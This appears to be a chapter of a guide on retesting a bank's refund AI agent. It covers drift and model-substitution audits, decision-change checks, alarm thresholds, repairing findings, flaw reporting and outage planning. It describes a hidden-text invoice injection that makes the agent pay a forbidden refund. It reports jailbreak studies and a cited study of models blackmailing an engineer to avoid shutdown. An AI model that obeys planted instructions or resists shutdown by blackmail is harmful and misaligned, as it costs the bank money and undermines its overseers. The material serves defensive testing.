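The buyer first chooses 25 messages like those its customers send. In January, it sends each message ten times to the agent that passed the acceptance test, starting a new conversation every time, and stores the 250 replies as a reference. In March, it sends the same messages again, ten times each. It then removes dates and account balances from both sets of replies because these would differ even if the agent had not changed.

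The bank then measures how far apart the two sets are. Gao and colleagues compare two replies position by position and count the matches. Let the similarity of two replies be the share of positions where both have the same character. For each message, the bank averages the similarity over pairs of January replies, over pairs of March replies, and over pairs with one reply from each month. The distance is

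distance = similarity within January + similarity within March − 2 × similarity between the months

If the agent has not changed, a March reply should resemble the January replies about as much as they resemble one another, so the distance should be close to zero. Suppose that, over all 25 messages, the average similarity between replies is 0.30 and 0.32 within the two months and 0.27 across them. The distance is then 0.30 + 0.32 − (2 × 0.27) = 0.08.

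To test whether chance could explain a distance of 0.08, the software pools the 20 replies to each message, splits them at random into two sets of ten, and recalculates the distance. It does this 1,000 times. The splits ignore the month each reply came from, so these distances show what chance alone produces. If only four of the 1,000 reach 0.08, a distance this large would occur about 0.4% of the time without any change to the model, and a bank that had set its alarm threshold at 1% would investigate.

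In simulations with an average of ten replies per prompt, the test detected compressed and watermarked models a median of 77.4% of the time. (A watermark is a hidden pattern that identifies text as a model's work.) It was much worse at detecting a mild compression that halves the precision of the weights. A bank that ran the test once would therefore miss many real changes, but it would catch some of them by repeating the test.

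Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints in the summer of 2024, where an endpoint is one company's service for one model. Nine companies were selling access to four of Meta's Llama models, and the test compared their output with output from Meta's published weights. Eleven of the 31 endpoints differed significantly. Every Perplexity endpoint failed, while Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed throughout. Liang co-founded Together AI, a conflict of interest the paper discloses, but the data and code are public and each audit cost less than $1, so a sceptic could check the method. The services have changed since 2024, so the 35% failure rate is a poor guide to any of them now.

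### Cheaper checks on the model

Running that test every hour on a model at GPT-4.1's prices would cost about $146 a year. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that cuts this to $0.14. Before a model writes each word or part of a word, it assigns a probability to every candidate, and some services report the highest ones. The researchers sent the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities for the first piece of the reply. They then compared the averages with a permutation test, which reshuffles the data to check whether a difference could be due to chance. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of extra training.

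Researchers monitored 189 endpoints from ten companies hourly for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.9 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models with published weights, and none occurred at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The researchers could not confirm the changes. Of the four companies they asked, two did not reply and two said they could not share details, though one of these two, Nebius, added that it makes changes regularly.

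Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, reported these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* therefore uses only the text of the responses. It finds short prompts for which two words are almost equally likely to begin the response, because even a tiny change to the model can then change which word it produces. Over 23 days, daily checks found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints. Together AI's public record confirmed one of them: the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. Hourly checks would have cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year.

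This method works best with the model's randomness turned down as far as possible. Anthropic no longer lets customers adjust that setting on its newer models, so the method would probably work less well on an agent built on Claude. Both cheap methods also need direct access to the model, which the software company has and the bank does not. The bank could ask the company to run one and share the alarms. If the bank's check found a change in the agent and the company's check found none in the model, the bank and the company would know to look first at the agent's instructions, filters and tools.

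### Auditing for substituted models

Some researchers have looked for deliberate substitution, in which a company charges for one model and supplies a cheaper one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined resellers that offer access to well-known models without the developers' permission. Of 24 endpoints at three resellers, 11 failed an identity check. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. These results are weak evidence about large cloud hosts, but they are a good reason for the bank to ask which company bills its vendor for the model.

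Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, studied how a dishonest supplier could avoid detection. Software trained to recognise models by their writing style could not tell compressed models from the originals, and was right about half the time. The 2024 test did better on larger models, but when a compressed model supplied only 20% of the replies, the test caught it about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag an unchanged model. A supplier could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. The bank should therefore keep its test messages private and replace some of them regularly.

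Honest suppliers cause a different problem, because they run the same model on different hardware and with different settings. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) ask endpoints for random numbers and strings, since models produce distinctive patterns when asked for random output. They found differences in 14 of 15 pairs of endpoints that were supposed to serve the same model, which they attribute to compression and software. When a substitute model answered 30% of requests, the method detected it 85% of the time on average, among pairs of models different enough for it to distinguish. The bank could not easily use this method itself, because a well-instructed refund agent would probably decline to generate random digits.

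Other tests compare a service with a trusted copy of the model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares each reply with about 100 from the trusted copy, according to *DiFR* (2025). *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, reports that this test and the 2024 test lose their power to detect substitution once testers allow for suppliers' legitimate settings. In the paper's controlled comparison, neither test detected any substitution with 200 requests and 10% substitution.

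*API-TAIL* tries to distinguish a substitute model from an honest change of settings by measuring how surprising the replies are to a trusted copy of the advertised model. An honest change tends to make all the replies a little more or less surprising, while a substitute adds a few very surprising ones, so the method corrects for the general shift and counts the replies that still stand out. It raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time on 26 honest endpoints, and caught 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. But it caught none in one set-up, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model. It also needs the advertised model's weights, so it cannot check an agent built on Claude or GPT.

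A trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that can show which software and model it is running, could provide stronger proof. In a test by Cai and colleagues, using one reduced the number of words a busy service could produce by less than 3%. A supplier could more simply label each version of a model with a code calculated from its contents, so that the code changes if anyone alters the model. The host Replicate already does this. Both measures depend on the supplier's cooperation, and Abraham and Bucknall found no developer that lets outsiders confirm that the model answering them is the one described in its safety report.

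### Telling harmful changes from harmless ones

Every method so far detects differences, most of which do not matter to a bank. Gao and colleagues found that the distance between endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in the gaps between their scores on a programming test. The bank therefore has to check the agent's decisions separately from its wording.

*RADE* (2026) suggests measuring the share of requests whose outcome changes between versions. For the refund agent, the outcome is whether it pays, refuses or refers the customer to staff. Suppose the bank runs 200 past requests before and after two updates.

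| | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | The developer made the model friendlier | The software company misstated the refund deadline in the agent's instructions |
| Replies | Longer and warmer | The same standard message: "We have reviewed your request and will email you the result" |
| Check on wording | Clear difference | No difference |
| Decisions that changed | 3 of 200 (1.5%) | 14 of 200 (7%) |
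| Direction | 2 to paying, 1 to refusing | 13 to paying, 1 to refusing |

The bank also needs to know how often the agent's decisions change without an update. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2023 study of ChatGPT in which the same version gave a different answer 2.8% or 7.0% of the time when asked again. If the refund agent normally changes 1.5% of its decisions, update A has probably not harmed them. Update B has changed many more, nearly all in the same direction. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split as uneven as 13 to 1 would occur less than 1 time in 500. At $200 each, those 13 payments could cost the bank $2,600.

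A changed decision may be an improvement, so someone has to compare it with the correct answer. The decision can also stay the same while the content gets worse, for example if the agent still refuses a claim correctly but gives the customer the wrong deadline for an appeal. It helps to check several things separately, because a single overall score could hide a change. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), one measure of a model's behaviour halved between June and August while a related one stayed the same, even though the model's name had not changed.

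### A retesting schedule

The bank can combine these checks in a short daily test. It might send the agent 50 past refund requests, 25 attacks that worked before the software company's repairs, and the 25 messages for the wording check, once each. At five cents a run, these 100 runs would cost $5 a day, or $1,825 a year. The bank should run the test on the live agent, since an update may never reach the test copy. It can use invented customers and have the payment system hold any refund to them.

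Some events justify a larger test even if the daily results haven't changed. Abraham and Bucknall propose that regulators require developers to re-evaluate a model when its abilities or refusals change beyond a set threshold, and to disclose changes to components such as instructions, filters and tools. A bank could use a simpler version of these requirements.

| Event | What the bank repeats |
|---|---|
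| New model or model version | Acceptance test, adversarial test and silent running |
| New instructions or filters | Acceptance test and automated attacks |
| New tool, permission or refund limit | Adversarial test, with new goals for what the agent can now do |
| New cloud host or compressed model | Acceptance test, automated attacks and wording check |
| New refund policy | Acceptance test, after clerks have settled the correct answers again |
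| Confirmed alarm from the daily test | Acceptance test and automated attacks, while staff take over refunds if necessary |

For planned changes, the bank should finish the test before customers get the new version, and apply the original pass marks unless it has a written reason to change them. *RADE* recommends using both a permanent set of cases and a fresh one. The bank could keep 400 of its 500 refund requests and draw the other 100 from the previous month, which would show whether the agent had improved only on the old cases.

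Repeating the whole ten-day adversarial test four times a year would cost $120,000 ($30,000 each time), twice the software company's $60,000 fee in the earlier example. A cheaper repeat could use the 550 acceptance cases, 8,000 automated attacks and two days' work by both testers. Each time, the runs would cost about $430 and the testers $6,000, so four repeats would cost about $26,000. The bank could save the ten-day test for a new model or a large increase in the agent's powers.

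### Keeping false alarms manageable

Staff will soon ignore a daily test that keeps raising false alarms. If each of the agent's decisions has a 2% chance of changing at random, at least one of the 50 daily decisions will change on about 64% of days. The bank could instead raise an alarm when five or more change on the same day, which would happen by chance about once a year. It could add a second alarm for any request whose decision differs from the reference three days in a row, which would happen by chance about once in seven years across the 50 requests. A few borderline requests may change much more often than 2% of the time, and the bank should remove them from the daily set or judge them separately.

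The second alarm would catch a small, lasting fault that never affects five decisions in one day, but the agent could make the same mistake for three days before anyone looked. A successful attack or a leaked address should therefore raise an alarm the first time it happens.

The wording check needs more replies than one day provides, so the bank can pool a week's replies and run the comparison every Monday. With the threshold at 1%, the bank would expect a false alarm about once every two years. A daily comparison at 5% would produce about 18 false alarms a year. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* used a much stricter rule because its hourly checks created so many opportunities for false alarms. It reported a change only when the distance was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also large in absolute terms.

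The bank should compare each week's replies with the January reference, because a series of small changes could each pass a comparison with the week before. After accepting an update, the bank collects a new reference and keeps the old one.

Once a year, the bank should review the tests themselves. Its clerks can check the stored answers against the current refund policy, and its testers can update the threat model and replace attacks that are no longer realistic. The bank should also check any model it uses as a judge, both at the yearly review and whenever that model's version changes. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared successive versions of models that grade essays, and in all five comparisons the new version was harsher or more lenient than the old one. If the judge becomes more lenient, the bank may record an improvement in an agent that has not changed.

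## Repairing what tests find and preparing for failure

Suppose one of the bank's testers uploads an invoice that contains a sentence in white type on a white background, invisible to a human reader. The agent reads the sentence, which says that a supervisor has approved the claim, and pays a $200 refund that the policy forbids. The test has found a fault, but customers and the bank are no safer until someone repairs it and checks the repair.

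### From report to closure

The tester repeats the attempt 20 times, starting fresh each time, and the agent pays six times. The tester then sends the same invoice 20 times without the hidden sentence, and the agent never pays. If the sentence made no difference, all six payments would fall in the first set only about 1% of the time. Without the second set, the software company might spend a week working on hidden text when the invoice's date was the real cause.

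Next the bank rates the finding. A draft scale from Anthropic for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). It combines four scores: how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort an attack needs, and how easily someone could discover the technique. Reviewers may raise the resulting level but not lower it. The bank could copy that rule so a department eager to launch cannot get a rating lowered.

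The scale does not cover fraud, and its first question is a poor fit for a refund agent. A jailbreak gets the lowest rating if attackers could do the same thing with tools they already have. That makes sense for knowledge about cyberattacks, but this bank would still lose its $200 even if every other bank's agent fell for the same invoice. The bank should ask how much each successful attack costs and whether it can recover the money. Any customer can upload an invoice, and the attack works about three times in ten, so the bank rates the finding as high. Until the repair is ready, it sends every request with an attachment to staff.

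Three parties could have prevented the payment. The developer's model followed instructions in a document, the software company's program passed invisible text to the model, and the bank's payment system did not compare the claim with the purchase record. The developer is unlikely to retrain a model for one bank, so the bank reports the flaw to the developer and assigns the urgent repairs to the software company and the bank's own payments team. One named person decides when to close the finding.

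The software company adds a filter that removes invisible text and blocks documents that seem to contain instructions. The bank's testers then get the following results, which are invented for illustration.

| Test | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Original invoice | Agent paid 6 of 20 | Agent paid 0 of 20 |
| Same sentence, reworded | Agent paid 84 of 300 | Agent paid 0 of 300 |
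| New attacks by testers who have studied the filter | Not run | Agent paid 9 of 300 |
| Valid requests (pass mark: at most 7 refusals in 350) | Agent refused 5 of 350 | Agent refused 19 of 350 |

The repair is incomplete, although it looks complete in the first two rows. An adaptive attacker still succeeds 3% of the time (third row), and the agent now fails its acceptance test (fourth row), perhaps because the filter blocks legitimate invoices that contain phrases such as "refund to the original card". The company has to narrow the filter, and the testers then have to rerun all four tests.

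Once the agent passes, the bank keeps the original invoice and several of the nine newer attacks as regression tests, which check whether an old fault has returned. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also describes regression tests for jailbreaks from earlier rounds, alongside a new round of red teaming.

A real repair in June 2026 followed similar steps. Amazon researchers had found a technique that made Claude Fable 5 identify software flaws its safeguards should have stopped it from looking for. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same flaws in the company's tests, and it judged the behaviour borderline. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extremely strong.

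The 99% applies only to the technique in Amazon's report, so it corresponds to the table's first row. Anthropic gives no figure for the extra false alarms, and a software company would need that figure to predict how many of its users the filter will interrupt.

Outside testers may also be unable to verify a repair. Britain's AISI defeated the cybersecurity safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. OpenAI then updated them, but The Decoder reports that AISI could not verify the final version. A bank that cannot verify a vendor's repair should record the repair but keep the finding open.

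### Where to make the repair

| Place | Who can change it | Effect on the hidden instruction | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Model developer | The model obeys text in documents less often | The bank cannot demand it, and the next version may behave differently |
| Filter | Software company | Suspicious documents never reach the model | New wording may get through, and some honest documents will not |
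| Permissions | Bank | A misled agent can do less | Staff must handle more requests |

Repairing the model and the filter makes an attack less likely to succeed, while changing permissions reduces what each successful attack costs the bank, however skilled the attacker is. The table shows what 1,000 fraudulent attempts in one night would cost the bank under different repairs. The last column assumes the attacker finds a version of the attack that always works.

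| Repair | Success rate now | Loss now | Loss if every attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | $60,000 | $200,000 |
| Filter | 3% | $6,000 | $200,000 |
| Refund limit lowered to $50 | 30% | $15,000 | $50,000 |
| Filter and $50 limit | 3% | $1,500 | $50,000 |
| Filter, $50 limit and $5,000 daily ceiling | 3% | $1,500 | $5,000 |

The filter looks better than the lower limit against the attack the bank knows about, but worse once an attacker gets past the filter. The bank still needs the daily ceiling, because a lower limit does not cap the number of payments.

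Both controls have drawbacks, and neither protects account details. If 400 of the day's requests are for more than $50 and each takes a clerk two minutes, the lower limit adds more than 13 hours of work a day. An attacker can also use up the ceiling on purpose, leaving honest customers waiting until a clerk takes over.

### Whether testing makes systems safer

The best public evidence that safeguards can improve comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute's experts measured how long it took them to get two leading models, released six months apart, to answer requests about biological misuse. The first took 10 minutes, with a technique that was already public. The second took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new technique. The experts still succeeded both times, and they have found a universal jailbreak, one that works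 across a range of malicious requests, in every system they have tested.

Two models are weak evidence of a trend, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of testing from everything else the developers did in between. The UK AI Security Institute credits extra layers of safeguards, including better safety training, live monitoring, and more work on finding and fixing jailbreaks. General ability seems to matter little. Across the models in one public competition, differences in ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack, so the bank should not expect a newer model to be harder to fool just because it is more capable.

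The gains are also uneven. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. The research organisation FAR.AI compared four leading models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) and found that the cost of reliably defeating their safeguards varied more than a hundredfold. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol that cost less than an estimated $14,000.

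Refund fraud is probably nearer to the 10-minute end, because developers have put most of their effort into preventing catastrophic misuse. The institute also suggests that subjects with few innocent uses may be easier to defend, whereas a forbidden refund request can look exactly like an honest one. The hours of expert effort measure only how long it takes to discover a technique the first time. If the expert posts it online, the next attacker may need only a minute.

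A developer's score on its own tests is harder to interpret. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These results are more useful to a buyer if the tests include jailbreaks that OpenAI had not prepared for.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) shows how much a model's improvement on a test can differ from its improvement more widely. Anthropic had found that its models sometimes misbehaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. To fix this, the team first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on situations much like those in the test.

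| Training material | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with better ethical reasoning in the answers | About 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much text | About 1% |
| Conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the model gives advice | About 1% |

The fourth row is an almost complete success by the test's measure, but training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of repair risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

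The advice conversations in the last row used about a twenty-eighth as much text as the fourth row, and they looked much less like the test because the user, not the model, had to make the decision. The model trained on them also did better on the audit. The quality of the reasoning seems to have been essential. When the team left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of its principles, misbehaviour on the test was 19%.

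The experiments used small and mid-sized Claude models, and the team does not fully understand why some of its methods work. The experiments also concern a model's own conduct, whereas the bank worries about customers deceiving its agent. Still, a vendor could use a buyer's test cases to make the same kind of repair, whether or not it meant to mislead anyone.

The bank can guard against this by withholding some attacks. If its testers wrote 20 templates, it could give the software company 15 and keep five that work in different ways. Suppose the repair cuts the success rate from 12% to zero on the 15, but only from 11% to 10% on the five. The company has then blocked little beyond the attacks it was shown. Each withheld template is useful only until the bank reveals it, so the testers need to keep writing new ones.

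### Reports from outsiders

The next person to discover the hidden-text trick may be a customer or an independent researcher with no obvious place to report it. The flaw could lie with the bank, the software company or the model developer, and it may affect other companies' agents too. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know about the existing channels.

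One of OpenAI's forms has 7 fields, while the one from MITRE, an American research organisation, has 53. Three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports. Most have a field for the model's name but not for its version or how the person accessed it, details a developer needs to reproduce the fault. Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors whose models may share the weakness. The person who found it must therefore fill in a separate form for each company, and may well stop after the first.

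Their alternative, FLARE-AI, is a single open-source form for reporting all kinds of AI flaws. The reporter first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. These answers determine which later questions appear. Six fields are required, and a full report has up to 30. The reporter can download the result or send it to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and incident databases at once, in a format their software can process.

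Security researchers tried early versions of the FLARE-AI form by reporting real flaws they had found, and the team changed the form in response. The team has not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs, and it leaves flaws that spread through a supply chain, such as from a model to the products built on it, to future work. The bank's agent is such a product, so the bank should publish its own reporting address and pass relevant reports along the chain. It should also ask each reporter whether the flaw is already public, because a public flaw may leave the bank an hour to respond instead of a month. Only two of the 12 existing systems include this question.

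People who look for flaws in good faith can face legal trouble. Standard terms often forbid adversarial testing, so anyone who reports a weakness, usually under their own name, may be admitting to a breach of contract. Longpre and colleagues consider safe harbours essential. These are promises, in law or from a company, not to punish testers who keep to certain conditions. Without them, cautious researchers may not report what they find, while others may post the method on social media.

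A bank has reason to be wary of a broad promise. A fraudster caught with three false refunds could claim to be a researcher, and an honest tester on the live system might open a stranger's account. The bank could avoid much of this by requiring testers to use only their own accounts, stop after the first success, return the money, and report the flaw within two days. These conditions would exclude someone who kept three refunds and told nobody.

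The bank can promise not to sue, but it cannot waive the model developer's terms or bind a prosecutor, so complete protection would require legislation. Possessing child sexual abuse images can be a crime even if someone has them only as evidence of a flaw, so FLARE-AI does not accept such reports and directs people to the proper authorities.

### Losing a model overnight

Some failures have nothing to do with the agent's behaviour. On June 12, 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend foreign nationals' access to them. The order followed Amazon's report. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

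A post by Willison (2026), also titled *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, includes a log from a script that greeted the model about once a minute. The last reply came at 9:57pm. At 9:59pm, four hours and 38 minutes after the order reached Anthropic, the service returned an error message recommending Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on July 1, after 18 full days.

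A contract requiring advance notice could not have prevented this, because Anthropic had to obey the order at once. The damage was probably modest, since few companies would have moved important work to a three-day-old model and Anthropic's other models kept running. In *Anthropic's Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity*, Willing (2026) nevertheless calls the shutdown a warning for customer service leaders. The same order against a model that had been in use for a year would have stopped far more products.

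To get through such a weekend, the bank must first notice the failure. A script like Willison's would detect a dead service within a minute or two. It would not detect an agent that still responds but refuses everyone, so the bank should also monitor the hourly number of refunds, refusals and referrals to staff. Someone must be on duty to receive the alert on a Friday night.

That person needs a stop control and the authority to use it without calling a meeting. The control should cancel, inside the bank's own systems, the agent's permission to make payments, because telling a misled agent to stop may not work. Ideally, it has one setting that stops refunds but lets the agent answer questions, and another that takes the agent offline. Either way, the bank needs a list of unfinished requests, or some customers will get two refunds and others none.

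Clerks then take over, if the bank still employs enough of them. Suppose 1,000 requests arrive each day, each takes a clerk six minutes, and the bank has four clerks working eight hours a day. They can settle 320 requests a day, so after 18 days 12,240 customers would be waiting. If a simple web form with fixed rules settled half the requests, the backlog would be 3,240. Two more trained clerks could clear most of that, but the bank would have to find them before the emergency.

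Forrester's *Total Recall* blames dependence on a single source more than it blames the government. It recommends software that can redirect work to another provider, backup models the company has tested in advance, and a list of every process that depends on a particular model. The bank's list might show that the refund agent uses one model to talk to customers and another to read invoices, and that losing either one could stop refunds.

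The bank should run the acceptance test and the stored attacks on a backup model before relying on it. The attacks should include the hidden-text invoice, because a repair tuned to the main model may not work on the backup. The bank should also find out whether the software company can switch models without rewriting the agent's instructions. A full second vendor gives more protection, but at $60,000 a year it may cost more than the extra clerks.

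### Backups that fail together

Products with different names, owners and prices can still become unavailable at the same time. Amazon's report concerned Fable 5, but the government's order also covered Mythos 5, the same model with looser safeguards. Anthropic also had to restore Fable 5 separately at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so a company with access to the model through a second cloud host would still have had no backup.

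Two products that use the same model can be down at the same time far more often than two that fail independently. Suppose each product is unavailable 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. If they share a model whose failures account for 0.8 percentage points of each product's 1%, both are down about 0.8% of the time, or 70 hours a year, which is 80 times as long.

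Two products built on the same model can also have the same weakness. An invoice that misleads one agent may mislead the other, so an attack could continue even after a bank switches products. Using different models offers only some protection, since attacks often transfer between them.

| Backup | If the developer withdraws one model | If the developer's whole service fails | If an attack works on the main model |
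|---|---|---|---|
| Same model through another cloud host | Fails too | Probably works | Probably fails too |
| Another model from the same developer | Works | Fails too | May fail too |
| A model from another developer | Works | Works | More likely to resist, but needs testing |
| Clerks and a web form | Works | Works | Hidden text has no effect, though people can be deceived in other ways |

Two developers can still depend on the same government. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that on June 26, two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. This was much less disruptive than that order because it delayed a new product and took nothing away from existing customers. Forrester suggests that companies consider providers in other regions or models that they run themselves. A bank that runs its own model avoids a remote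 shutdown but has to supply the filters and monitoring that a developer would otherwise provide.

The bank should ask every vendor which model, developer and cloud host its product uses, and ask again when the product changes. The bank may discover that its refund agent, its fraud alerts and the software its clerks use to draft replies all rely on one developer. A failure at that developer could then stop the refund agent and, at the same time, the tools clerks need to take over its work.

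### Rehearsing the exit

An untested plan is likely to contain mistakes. Once or twice a year, the bank can switch the agent off for four hours and handle refunds without it. It should record how long staff took to notice, who used the stop control, how many requests the clerks settled and how many they got wrong. The first rehearsal can be on a quiet Tuesday morning, with everyone told in advance. A later one should start on a Friday evening, when the bank may find that the only person who can cancel the agent's payment permission has gone home, or that the clerks' passwords for the old refund system have expired.

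The bank also needs to rehearse leaving a vendor for good. It asks the vendor for a full export of its conversation logs and settings, loads them into another system, and checks that someone can read them. It then runs its stored tests on the replacement it would choose today. If the export takes six weeks, the bank finds out while the vendor is still in business and wants to keep the contract.

Returning to normal also takes care. Fable 5 came back with a new filter that blocks more harmless requests than before, so a bank whose agent depended on it would have needed to repeat the acceptance test before letting the agent make payments again. The bank could start the agent with refunds of up to $20, as at launch, and keep the clerks on until they had cleared the backlog.
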